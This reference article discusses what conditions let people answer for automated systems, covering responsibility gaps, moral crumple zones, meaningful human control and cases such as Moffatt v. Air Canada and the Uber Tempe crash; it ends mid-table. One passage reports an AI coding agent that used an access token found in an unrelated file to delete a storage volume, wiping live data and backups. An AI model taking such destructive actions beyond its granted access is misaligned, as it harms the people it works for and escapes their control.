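# Minimal Conditions for Human Responsibility for Automated Systems

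## What it means to answer for an automated system

Human responsibility for automated systems is a topic in moral philosophy, law and computer science. It concerns what must be true of people and organisations for somebody to be able to explain, justify and correct what software decides or does for them. The software may be a simple rule that stops a payment when a form is late, or an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal by using software tools and taking many actions of its own. Much of the literature is about how to divide responsibility after something has gone wrong. A prior question is what minimal conditions must be met for there to be anyone to hold responsible.

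A recent case from New Zealand shows most of the difficulties. A law in force since 2 March 2026 requires the Ministry of Social Development to check about 330,000 clients a year and suspend assistance to those who do not return a form on time. According to the bill's explanatory note, cited in News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), automated decision making was to administer parts of these reviews. Nobody had written a clause to protect the Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement, and thousands of pensioners and veterans missed out on it. A staff member asked about this on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began. Senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem on 13 August, according to the ministry's own review, reported in News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). Later that month, the Prime Minister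 and the Social Development Minister assured Parliament that no benefits had been cut. Within days, the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some.

If one of those pensioners asked why the money stopped, a clerk could truthfully reply that a review of some other entitlement was outstanding. That would explain how the payment was stopped, but it wouldn't justify stopping it. The drafters left out a clause, executives put the process into operation, someone turned the rules into procedure and software, and ministers vouched for the result. Each can describe a part, but the pensioner may not be able to make any of them explain the whole. Looking for a malfunction doesn't help much either, since News Wire traces the winter payment errors to the missing clause, and software that applied the rules faithfully would have stopped the same payments.

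An automated system stays answerable to people when four conditions hold. Someone answers for the system (the person condition). Someone could have changed the outcome (the power condition) and had the knowledge and time to do so (the knowledge condition). Those affected can demand reasons and redress (the forum condition). A forum is the court, regulator, superior, public or affected person to whom someone owes an account. There is no agreed list of such conditions, and this reference made its own by grouping what existing accounts share.

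### Four senses of "responsible"

People who ask who is responsible may be asking different things. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- Causal responsibility: A was a cause of O, possibly one among many. The suggested test is whether A was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for O. Storms and software can pass it as well as people.
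- Role-responsibility: A's position carries tasks or duties. A fair role is clear, suits its context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with A's other duties.
- Legal liability: the law exposes A to punishment or to a claim for compensation.
- Moral responsibility: O came about through A's voluntary agency, so that others may reasonably ask A for reasons. If A also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care, others may fairly blame A.

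Under this scheme, an AI system can only cause things and have tasks. Porter and colleagues say this is because it cannot choose not to act as it does.

The paper tests the scheme on an invented accident at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it will hit a crewed vessel. Before the operator can change course, the link drops and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and salt covers the poorly maintained camera lenses. The collision-avoidance software cannot classify the obstacle in time, and the ship holds its course. The other crew realise this too late to get out of the way, and several of them die.

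Porter and colleagues draw this case as a diagram of actors and events joined by labelled arrows, then redraw it, adding one sense of responsibility at a time. The operator appears in the causal diagram for failing to send a signal, and in the role diagram for having a duty to send one. The moral diagram omits that failure because the operator had no connection and so could not have sent the signal. If the operator could have alerted the other crew and didn't, that is a separate omission, and the operator may well have to answer for it. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned, and could have foreseen what dirty cameras might lead to. The manufacturer decided that the system was safe to install, but whether it should have foreseen this particular failure is a harder question.

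Liability may fall on someone else. A lawyer for the families might pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, simply because a claim about cameras is easier to prove than one about a neural network. The case is fictional and its creators stipulate who had which duties, so it isn't evidence of how real accidents turn out. But it makes it hard to believe that the nearest human, the one who pays and the one who should explain must be the same person.

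### Answering, blame and payment

A person is answerable for an outcome if others can appropriately ask them to give reasons for it, whether or not blame follows. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) give the example of friends asking each other why they were late to an appointment or turned down a job offer, which need not be an accusation. They regard answerability, unlike culpability, as desirable because explaining oneself is part of living with other people.

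Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, treats responsibility as a weaker notion than praise or blame, and one that must be established before either. Blame also depends on questions that responsibility leaves open, such as whether the outcome was bad, whether the alternative was worse, and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently.

A person or institution can pay compensation without being at fault or explaining what happened. An employer may owe compensation for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong. A ministry could repay every pensioner in full without ever saying why the payments stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay compensation neglects answerability.

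Accountability is a relationship in which a person or body must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The accountable party need not be the one who caused the damage. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that institutions may choose someone for their ability to pay, their ability to give explanations or their place in a hierarchy. For example, a minister can have to explain a suspension to Parliament even if no minister ordered it.

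Even this undemanding kind of answering requires someone with power and knowledge. A spokesperson may have neither and still answer questions, but does so by passing on the reasons of people who had a choice and understood it. If the organisation had no such person, the spokesperson can only describe what the machine did.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle hold that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome only if the agent caused it and also met two other conditions. The control condition is that the agent could practically have chosen otherwise. The knowledge condition is that the agent was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

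A shore operator who sees a collision coming but has lost the link to the ship lacks control. Beckers gives the example of a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit, which fails the knowledge condition. That condition covers both what the agent foresaw and what the agent should have been able to foresee, so carelessness about finding out is generally no excuse.

Overseers of automated systems may lose control and knowledge together. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who had one. These self-reports don't establish that anyone actually knew less, but they suggest that taking away overseers' options could also weaken their sense of understanding what is going on.

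A person may have been able to choose otherwise without being able to prevent the outcome, though the two abilities are easily confused. Beckers discusses two snipers who hit the same victim in the heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, yet each is clearly responsible. The same is true of two officials who both approve a bad automated decision when either approval would have sufficed. The power condition therefore has to cover what people could have changed together. If it covered only what each person could have changed alone, it would excuse everyone whenever an organisation had enough redundant approvals.

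Researchers disagree about who can meet these conditions. Beckers wants a definition that applies to AI systems themselves, so he counts any action that results from a program running correctly as under the system's control. This stipulation works for a formal model, but it leaves out the idea of a choice that the agent could be asked to defend. The person condition follows Porter and colleagues, so only people and organisations can satisfy it.

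### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) addresses cases where a harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. It starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manual describes what the device will do, and an operator who uses the device accordingly takes on responsibility for the results. If the device departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. This division is fair because the manual lets the operator predict what the device will do and therefore control it.

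Learning machines make it harder to say who is responsible. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own parameters after installation to suit the building's traffic. It learns by trial and error while it works, so some errors are part of its design, and nobody could have predicted this one. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility, and calls these cases the responsibility gap. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

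A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Many accidents are nobody's fault and still leave no such gap. For example, if a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, people accept that nobody is responsible and share the cost.

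The weakest point of the argument is probably in a footnote, where Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He sets this aside as a different matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. It is a different matter if someone has to answer for that particular half hour, but the gap looks much smaller if it is enough that someone answers for installing a lift that would sometimes do this. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later handbook chapter, goes further and argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily lead to a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

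The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already described, in 1996, how responsibility can go missing without any learning machine. Cooper and colleagues, a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability from that work and bring them up to date:

- Many hands. Companies, teams, software modules and hardware all contribute to a system, and it is hard to isolate whose contribution did the harm. Developers now also build on models that other companies have trained, which themselves come from many hands.
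- Bugs. Developers present errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is at fault. Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because even a good classifier has an expected error rate.
- The computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine and stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting.
- Ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their products while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

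Nissenbaum's diagnosis implies different remedies from Matthias's. When many hands are involved, some people may well have had control and knowledge, but nobody can find them or make them step forward. Cooper and colleagues say that tracing harms from reused models is a technical challenge people can address. If Matthias is right about the lift, tracing will not find anyone who could have predicted that half hour. The New Zealand case looks much more like Nissenbaum's problem.

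Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the" responsibility gap is really at least four, with different causes:

- In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly take the blame, as with an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, as with a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with software.
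- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision, as when private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the welfare software of some US states.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Making manufacturers pay regardless of fault would compensate victims, but the doctor would still be unable to explain the diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally tolerable. Somebody may still have to explain an outcome even if nobody deserves blame for it.

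### Four existing lists, side by side

The table compares the four conditions with requirements proposed by other writers. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) give an account of meaningful human control, the kind of control that keeps people morally responsible for what a system does even when nobody operates it directly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) describes what makes an individual overseer effective. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) states four axioms for dividing responsibility among people and AI agents who act together.

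| Condition | Meaningful human control | Sterz and colleagues | Bovens | Tibebu and Shemtaga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Tracing: outcomes lead back to at least one person | Takes an overseer for granted | An actor who must explain and justify | Non-Vacuity: some agent bears a non-trivial share. Completeness: the shares add up to the whole |
| Power | Tracking: behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed | Causal power; self-control | No requirement | Attributability: only agents with a causal effect bear a share |
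| Knowledge | Tracing: that person understood the system and their own responsibility | Epistemic access; self-control | No requirement | Foreseeability Bound: no share exceeds the agent's ability to predict the outcome |
| Forum | No requirement | No requirement | A forum that can question, judge and bring consequences | No requirement |

The lists match only loosely in places. Self-control, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention, belongs partly under power and partly under knowledge. The lists were also written for different purposes. An overseer can be effective in Sterz and colleagues' sense even if no outsider has any right to ask questions, and an official can meet Bovens's definition without ever having understood or influenced the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga's formal framework includes a function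 that assigns remedies, but none of their four axioms constrains it.

Some of the differences are real disagreements. Tibebu and Shemtaga spread responsibility over human and artificial agents, so software could hold the largest share without breaking any axiom. Porter and colleagues would not count that as moral or legal responsibility, and it would not satisfy the person condition. Completeness is also contentious. Tracing requires only one suitable person, whereas Completeness requires all the responsibility for an outcome to be assigned, which is hard to reconcile with the view that some culpability gaps are tolerable.

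The four conditions also leave out the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues require these to be fitting, because someone with every power and all the relevant information may still not bother to act. The four-part arrangement relies on the forum condition to give people a motive, which will not always work, and it does little about active responsibility gaps. It also sets no thresholds. Sterz and colleagues accept that the power and knowledge an overseer needs vary with the context, and Tibebu and Shemtaga let whoever governs the system set the size of a non-trivial share. Finally, the conditions include no standard for a good answer. A ministry could meet all four and explain to the pensioner exactly why it suspended the payment, even if its reason was poor.

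## Finding the person or organisation that answers

An organisation can appear to meet the person condition by writing a name on a form. Checking whether the named person can really answer starts with a list of everyone who built, configured, bought, authorised or supervised the system. The next step is to establish which of them had a real part in the outcome.

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. The founder had given an AI coding agent a routine task, and the agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes away from the live system. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it deleted a storage volume, and the company lost its live database and its backups. The agent deleted the volume using an access token, a kind of digital key, that it had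 found in a file unrelated to the task.

At least four organisations belong on the list. The decisions in this table are inferred from each organisation's position, not taken from an investigation of the accident.

| Organisation | What it was placed to decide | What someone could ask it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Which task to give the agent, and what the agent could reach | Why could an agent doing routine work find a key to live data? |
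| Cursor, developer of the agent | Which actions the agent takes without approval | Which deletions need a person's consent, and why only those? |
| Anthropic, developer of the underlying model | How to train the model to deal with obstacles | What did testing show about destructive shortcuts? |
| Railway, the infrastructure provider | What a token permits, and what a deletion removes | Why could one deletion take the backups as well? |

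A person stays on the list if they decided something about the feature that caused the harm and the risk was theirs to consider. Helping to cause the outcome isn't enough. For example, if a bookkeeper paid for the agent's subscription, nobody would ask them to justify the deletion, even though it wouldn't have happened without the payment.

The person who starts an automated system may not be fully responsible for what it does. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that needs a human only to press a button at the start of each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that differs from the design. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible, because that person could neither foresee nor control the change. The robots didn't decide to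 adapt either, since their program made them adaptable from the beginning. If that is right, the people to ask about the change include whoever gave the robots this ability and whoever let them use it unsupervised.

Calderonio argues, in part, that a machine, unlike an organism, cannot object to the input that activates it. That looks doubtful for AI models that refuse some requests. The person condition doesn't depend on this claim, though, because a model that can refuse still leaves an injured customer with nobody to question. Some writers do count software among the responsible parties. Mälardalen University, summarising research that rejects the search for "a single guilty person", includes AI systems alongside designers, companies, regulators and users. It gives AI systems responsibility only for carrying out tasks such as monitoring, and no moral or legal responsibility, so at least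 one of the other parties still has to answer.

### An individual or an organisation

Many of the names left on such a list will be organisations, and philosophers disagree whether an organisation can itself answer for anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can, because it can weigh evidence, adopt aims and act on them through its procedures, and may reach conclusions that differ from its members'.

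Three officials might have to decide whether their agency should adopt a piece of software. The agency's rule is to adopt it if it is accurate and staff can correct its mistakes, and the officials vote on each question separately. One official thinks the software passes both tests, another thinks it is accurate but staff couldn't correct it, and the third thinks the reverse. Each test passes by two votes to one, so the agency adopts the software, although two of the three officials believe it should not. If a claimant later asks why, the answer is that the agency judged the software accurate and correctable by a majority vote on each test, not that any one official thought so. List and Pettit conclude that groups of this kind can bear responsibility in their own right. Otherwise, there might be nobody to answer for a serious harm when each member did only something minor or excusable.

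The objection is that a claimant can't meet an agency face to face. In a talk on accountability for autonomous agents, Giessler (2026) says that everyone is responsible, "just not enough". The people behind an agent are too remote for an injured person to confront, and the hierarchy insulates each of them. The same problem arises without AI agents, for example when a customer calls a large company about a bill.

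Naming only individuals can also let people avoid responsibility. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) takes up the political theorist Iris Marion Young's point that when responsibility means individual liability, people can plead that they didn't know enough, were working for someone else, or were powerless among so many other actors. As an alternative, Buddeberg draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a responsibility for finding problems, discussing them and making sure that someone has the task of dealing with them. Apel meant this shared responsibility to be the basis of individual responsibility, not a replacement for it.

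That suggests a division of labour, even if one finds Apel's idea of a responsibility shared by all humanity too broad for a billing dispute. The organisation should answer because it holds the contracts and the budget and will still exist when the project manager has left. It should also name an individual whom outsiders can reach, and who can obtain the reasons from colleagues and get a decision changed. People given only the organisation's name have no particular person to contact, and an employee who is named but can't obtain the reasons may have nothing to tell them.

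### The reply that the machine acted alone

An organisation might accept that it runs a system and still deny that it answers for what the system did. Air Canada came close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

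Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that identifying the responsible organisation can be enough to decide a case, since the tribunal didn't need to work out which employee should have checked the chatbot.

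California has put a similar principle into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The law does not decide whether the developer, the modifier or the user is responsible, and plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

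The excuse is probably appealing partly because of the word "autonomous". Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers use it for a system that carries out operations without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. Calling a failure "autonomous behaviour" can then seem to explain it while leaving out the people who set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. Medsker and Virmani also write that such failures are "everyone's and no one's", because no individual fully controls how data, objectives and live inputs interact. These claims are consistent only if someone can answer for an outcome without fully controlling it. The person condition assumes this, as people ordinarily do when they hold a restaurant owner responsible for a bad meal even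 though the owner doesn't control everything in the kitchen.

Some reformers would rather settle in advance who pays. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends changing the law so that service providers can be liable, because they are often best placed to compensate people. Like strict liability in general, this would not settle who has to explain what happened.

### The moral crumple zone

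Even when the law directs a claimant to an organisation, the organisation can pass the blame down to the employee closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

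One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which operators took much of the blame. A light had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation. In both cases the operators made mistakes in situations that other people had designed.

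A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is another often-cited but less clear-cut example. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* lists those who might be responsible: the safety driver behind the wheel, the engineers, Uber's leadership, and the regulators who had allowed the testing.

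The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. But the Board also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a system that usually works. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking when its own software was driving.

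In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez, the safety driver, had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so a fair list of those who should answer for the crash would include her. The case fits Elish's description in that only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although others had made the decisions about braking, staffing and monitoring. Uber did have to explain itself to the Board, which can make recommendations but cannot punish anyone. In a case like this, it is a mistake to stop the search at the first person who did something wrong.

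### Employees who answer for AI agents

Management advice now tells companies to give every AI agent a human owner. In September 2026, the MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers "will fail". *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 72% of the 29 respondents agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. The panel was small and the statement was blunt, so the percentages matter less than the accompanying advice. The recommendations included naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the enterprise that deploys it. As SmarterArticles observes, naming a person is much easier than governing a system well, and a court or a newspaper will look for the name first.

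Naming an owner is harder still when the work has several steps. One model may draft a plan, another retrieve the data, and a software tool carry out the action. According to SmarterArticles, a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility over such a sequence. This might happen if a different employee approves each step and nobody approves the whole. Several people would then own parts of the work, but nobody in the organisation could explain the result.

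*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides the best evidence of what answering for a machine is like. It reports interviews of about an hour and a half each with 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management. The interviewers asked who made the consequential decision in each workplace and who had to justify it or absorb the consequences. Physicians made the decisions and remained accountable for them, using the AI as an assistant. In banks, software approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. In the management group, the system's schedule or recommendation became the default, and a recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team.

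Elish's account gives reason to worry about people in the bank staff's position. One loan officer's customer referred a friend in very similar circumstances. The software approved one and refused the other, and the loan officer could only apologise. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed natural disasters or trouble with medical insurance. From experience, the managers believed that the refusals missed something, but the software gave them few ways to record an exception. Lee and colleagues call such an employee an "explainer-of-record", and use "accountability-authority asymmetry" to mean remaining accountable after authority has moved to the AI.

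Only five of the participants worked in finance, and each role came almost entirely from one industry, so the pattern might reflect lending more than automated decisions in general. The researchers did not interview the executives who bought the software, who might have described the arrangement differently. The bank staff came to answer for the software because they sat opposite the customer, not because they had been formally named owners of AI agents. A formal title could help if it came with the power to correct a refusal, but otherwise it would only make the existing arrangement official.

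A larger project offers some support. SmarterArticles reports that a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026, found that employers expected workers to justify and defend AI decisions they had not made. It also found that having to give explanations often turned into pressure to agree with the AI if workers had no way to go on learning from their listeners.

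Companies can also weaken the person condition by treating the agent as a member of staff. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes an experiment in which this framing shifted accountability away from humans and lowered the quality of their reviews, without making people more willing to adopt the technology. A survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers by the same researchers suggests that the practice is already common: 31% said they framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or work charts. Fortune (2026) argues that most companies teach employees how to get more out of AI but not how to lead it, so employees may give agents more autonomy than the work warrants.

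Lee and colleagues recommend that before organisations deploy a system, they ask where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what that person will need. At a bank, a loan officer who is accountable for the output might need a way to reopen a case. If the bank won't provide one, it should give customers the name of whoever refused, instead of the loan officer's name.

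### Whom people blame

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on how the public assigns responsibility, each with 200 participants. The experiments used bail cases adapted from Florida court data. An AI or a human advised on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants rated eight kinds of responsibility, including blame, liability, authority and the duty to oversee the task.

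Participants blamed the AI about as much as they blamed a human who had done the same job, and they expected both to justify themselves. However, they gave humans substantially more of the responsibility that comes before an outcome, such as having the task, the authority and the obligation to protect a defendant's rights.

Each of those cases involved a single adviser or decision maker. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined control shared between a human and a machine. Participants read about invented accidents in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. Roughly the same situation arose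 in Tempe, where the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and the human failed to look. The finding suggests that a crumple zone can form without anyone planning it.

These judgements depend on what people know. In the experiments, the researchers supplied all the facts, but after a real accident the companies involved control much of the information. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that software which gives reasons for its decisions may look like an agent that deserves blame, which obscures the developers' responsibility. It may also make the people it makes decisions about seem to be in control. If a bank tells a refused applicant which changes would have led to approval, the next refusal can look like the applicant's own fault. The argument draws on earlier studies of blame and does not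 test this effect directly. If it is right, the explanations that loan officers in the interview study wanted to pass on to customers could lead to those customers being blamed for later refusals.

The bail experiments give a clear reason not to let public blame decide who is responsible. If blame were enough to make someone responsible, the bail software would be responsible too, and a defendant would have nobody to question about it. Public opinion still matters in practice because jurors come from the public. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation in cars with shared control, and suggest that national law may have to set the safety standards.

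## Checking that someone could have changed the outcome

The power condition requires that someone, alone or with others, could have made the system act differently. The loan officers who apologised for refusals they couldn't reverse could truthfully say that nothing they did would have made a difference. The person with the power to change the outcome need not be the one closest to the system, and their chance to act may have come long before the harm.

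### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) developed an account of control over ordinary human actions that was later applied to machines. They hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it. First, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would have led the person to do so. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means they have come to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those effects.

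*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) illustrates both parts. Someone with agoraphobia may know that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. They recognise the reason to help but can't act on it, so they lack guidance control. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly picked a process that ignores reasons, so they can't blame the coin. Much the same seems true of a manager who knowingly hands decisions to software without finding out what it responds to.

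Guidance control depends on how the actual process would have responded in other circumstances, even if the person could not have brought those circumstances about. A person can therefore have it without being able to prevent the outcome. Beckers's two snipers, for example, can both have guidance control. The power condition requires somewhat more, and the snipers meet it only because the victim would have lived if both had held fire.

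Fischer and Ravizza's theory is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. It therefore suits cases where machines make decisions. If responsibility required a special human power to escape causes, handing any decision to a machine might be enough to end responsibility for it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn each part of guidance control into a requirement on the people and machine together. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

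The test for tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. A good record is therefore not enough to pass the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It turned out to be detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

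A self-driving car can pass this test with respect to one reason and fail it with respect to another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes such a case from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci. To fill in the details, suppose the car brakes for every pedestrian. Its passenger would rather get home safely than quickly, but the manufacturer has set the car to save time, so it takes a fast road with dangerous junctions. If the pedestrian had not been there, the car would have driven on, so it tracks the reason to brake. If the passenger had been in a hurry, the car would have taken the same road, so it doesn't track the passenger's plan, even on evenings when the fast road happens to be the safest. The passenger and the car together are a little like the person with agoraphobia, because the passenger recognises the reason to be careful but the car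 can't act on it.

Tracing might still succeed if an engineer chose the time-saving setting, understood its effects and accepted having to answer for them. But the engineer might assume that passengers will choose a cautious mode, while passengers assume that the car is already cautious. Then the passengers feel responsible for the journey but don't understand the car, and the engineer who does understand it doesn't feel responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

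The manufacturer could give the passenger a setting that changes the route. Another remedy is to change the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't safely handle cyclists and pedestrians may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane.

### Near and distant reasons

Near reasons, such as braking for a pedestrian, are simple and close in time to the action, while distant reasons, such as getting home safely, are broader and further from it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), quoted in Veluwenkamp (2022), imagine a car steering right. The driver intends to leave the motorway to get home, go to bed early and do well at work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't define the scale from near to distant exactly. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, uses it to place different people, with drivers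 at the near end and society's values and norms at the distant end. The passenger's plan to travel safely shows that one person can have reasons at several distances.

The distinction matters for power because a brake pedal gives its user some say over the next few seconds of a journey but very little over its purpose.

It is still unclear whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. A car, for example, might properly follow the traffic laws rather than its owner's interpretation of them. Veluwenkamp adds that "reason" can mean either a motive or a good reason. Someone who takes an umbrella because they believe it will rain has a motive for taking it, but if it isn't going to rain, there may be no good reason to. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track good reasons rather than motives, because theories of responsibility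 focus on good reasons. People overcome by addiction act on a motive, their craving, but they lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons to stop.

This creates a difficulty if, as many utilitarians think, good reasons are the same for everybody. The reason to avoid a crash is then as much the engineer's as the passenger's, and finding that the car tracks it reveals nothing about who controls the car. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

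- Deny that all good reasons are shared, which means rejecting many popular moral theories.
- Track motives after all, which means giving up the support of theories of responsibility.
- Let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge how the system behaves.

Veluwenkamp prefers to rely on tracing. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons worth tracking come from people's roles. A supervisor, for example, has a duty to their students that a stranger lacks, even if that duty ultimately rests on reasons everyone shares. They accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody has such a role.

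Veluwenkamp's preferred solution seems better for checking the power condition. A car with permanently fixed, cautious settings could track every good reason to drive carefully even though nobody could alter it. Tracking shows that a system responds to the right reasons, but checking for power also requires finding a person who could have made it respond differently. People may still use a system that meets both requirements for bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept about machines under meaningful human control.

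### Five points at which people can step in

Calvert reports three policies that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons. People can confine a system to set limits ("boxed autonomy"), keep control of every critical event ("denied autonomy"), or watch throughout and intervene when necessary ("supervised autonomy"). People can also act before deployment and after the harm. The table illustrates all five options with hypothetical measures for New Zealand's benefit suspensions.

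| Point | What officials could do | What this can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
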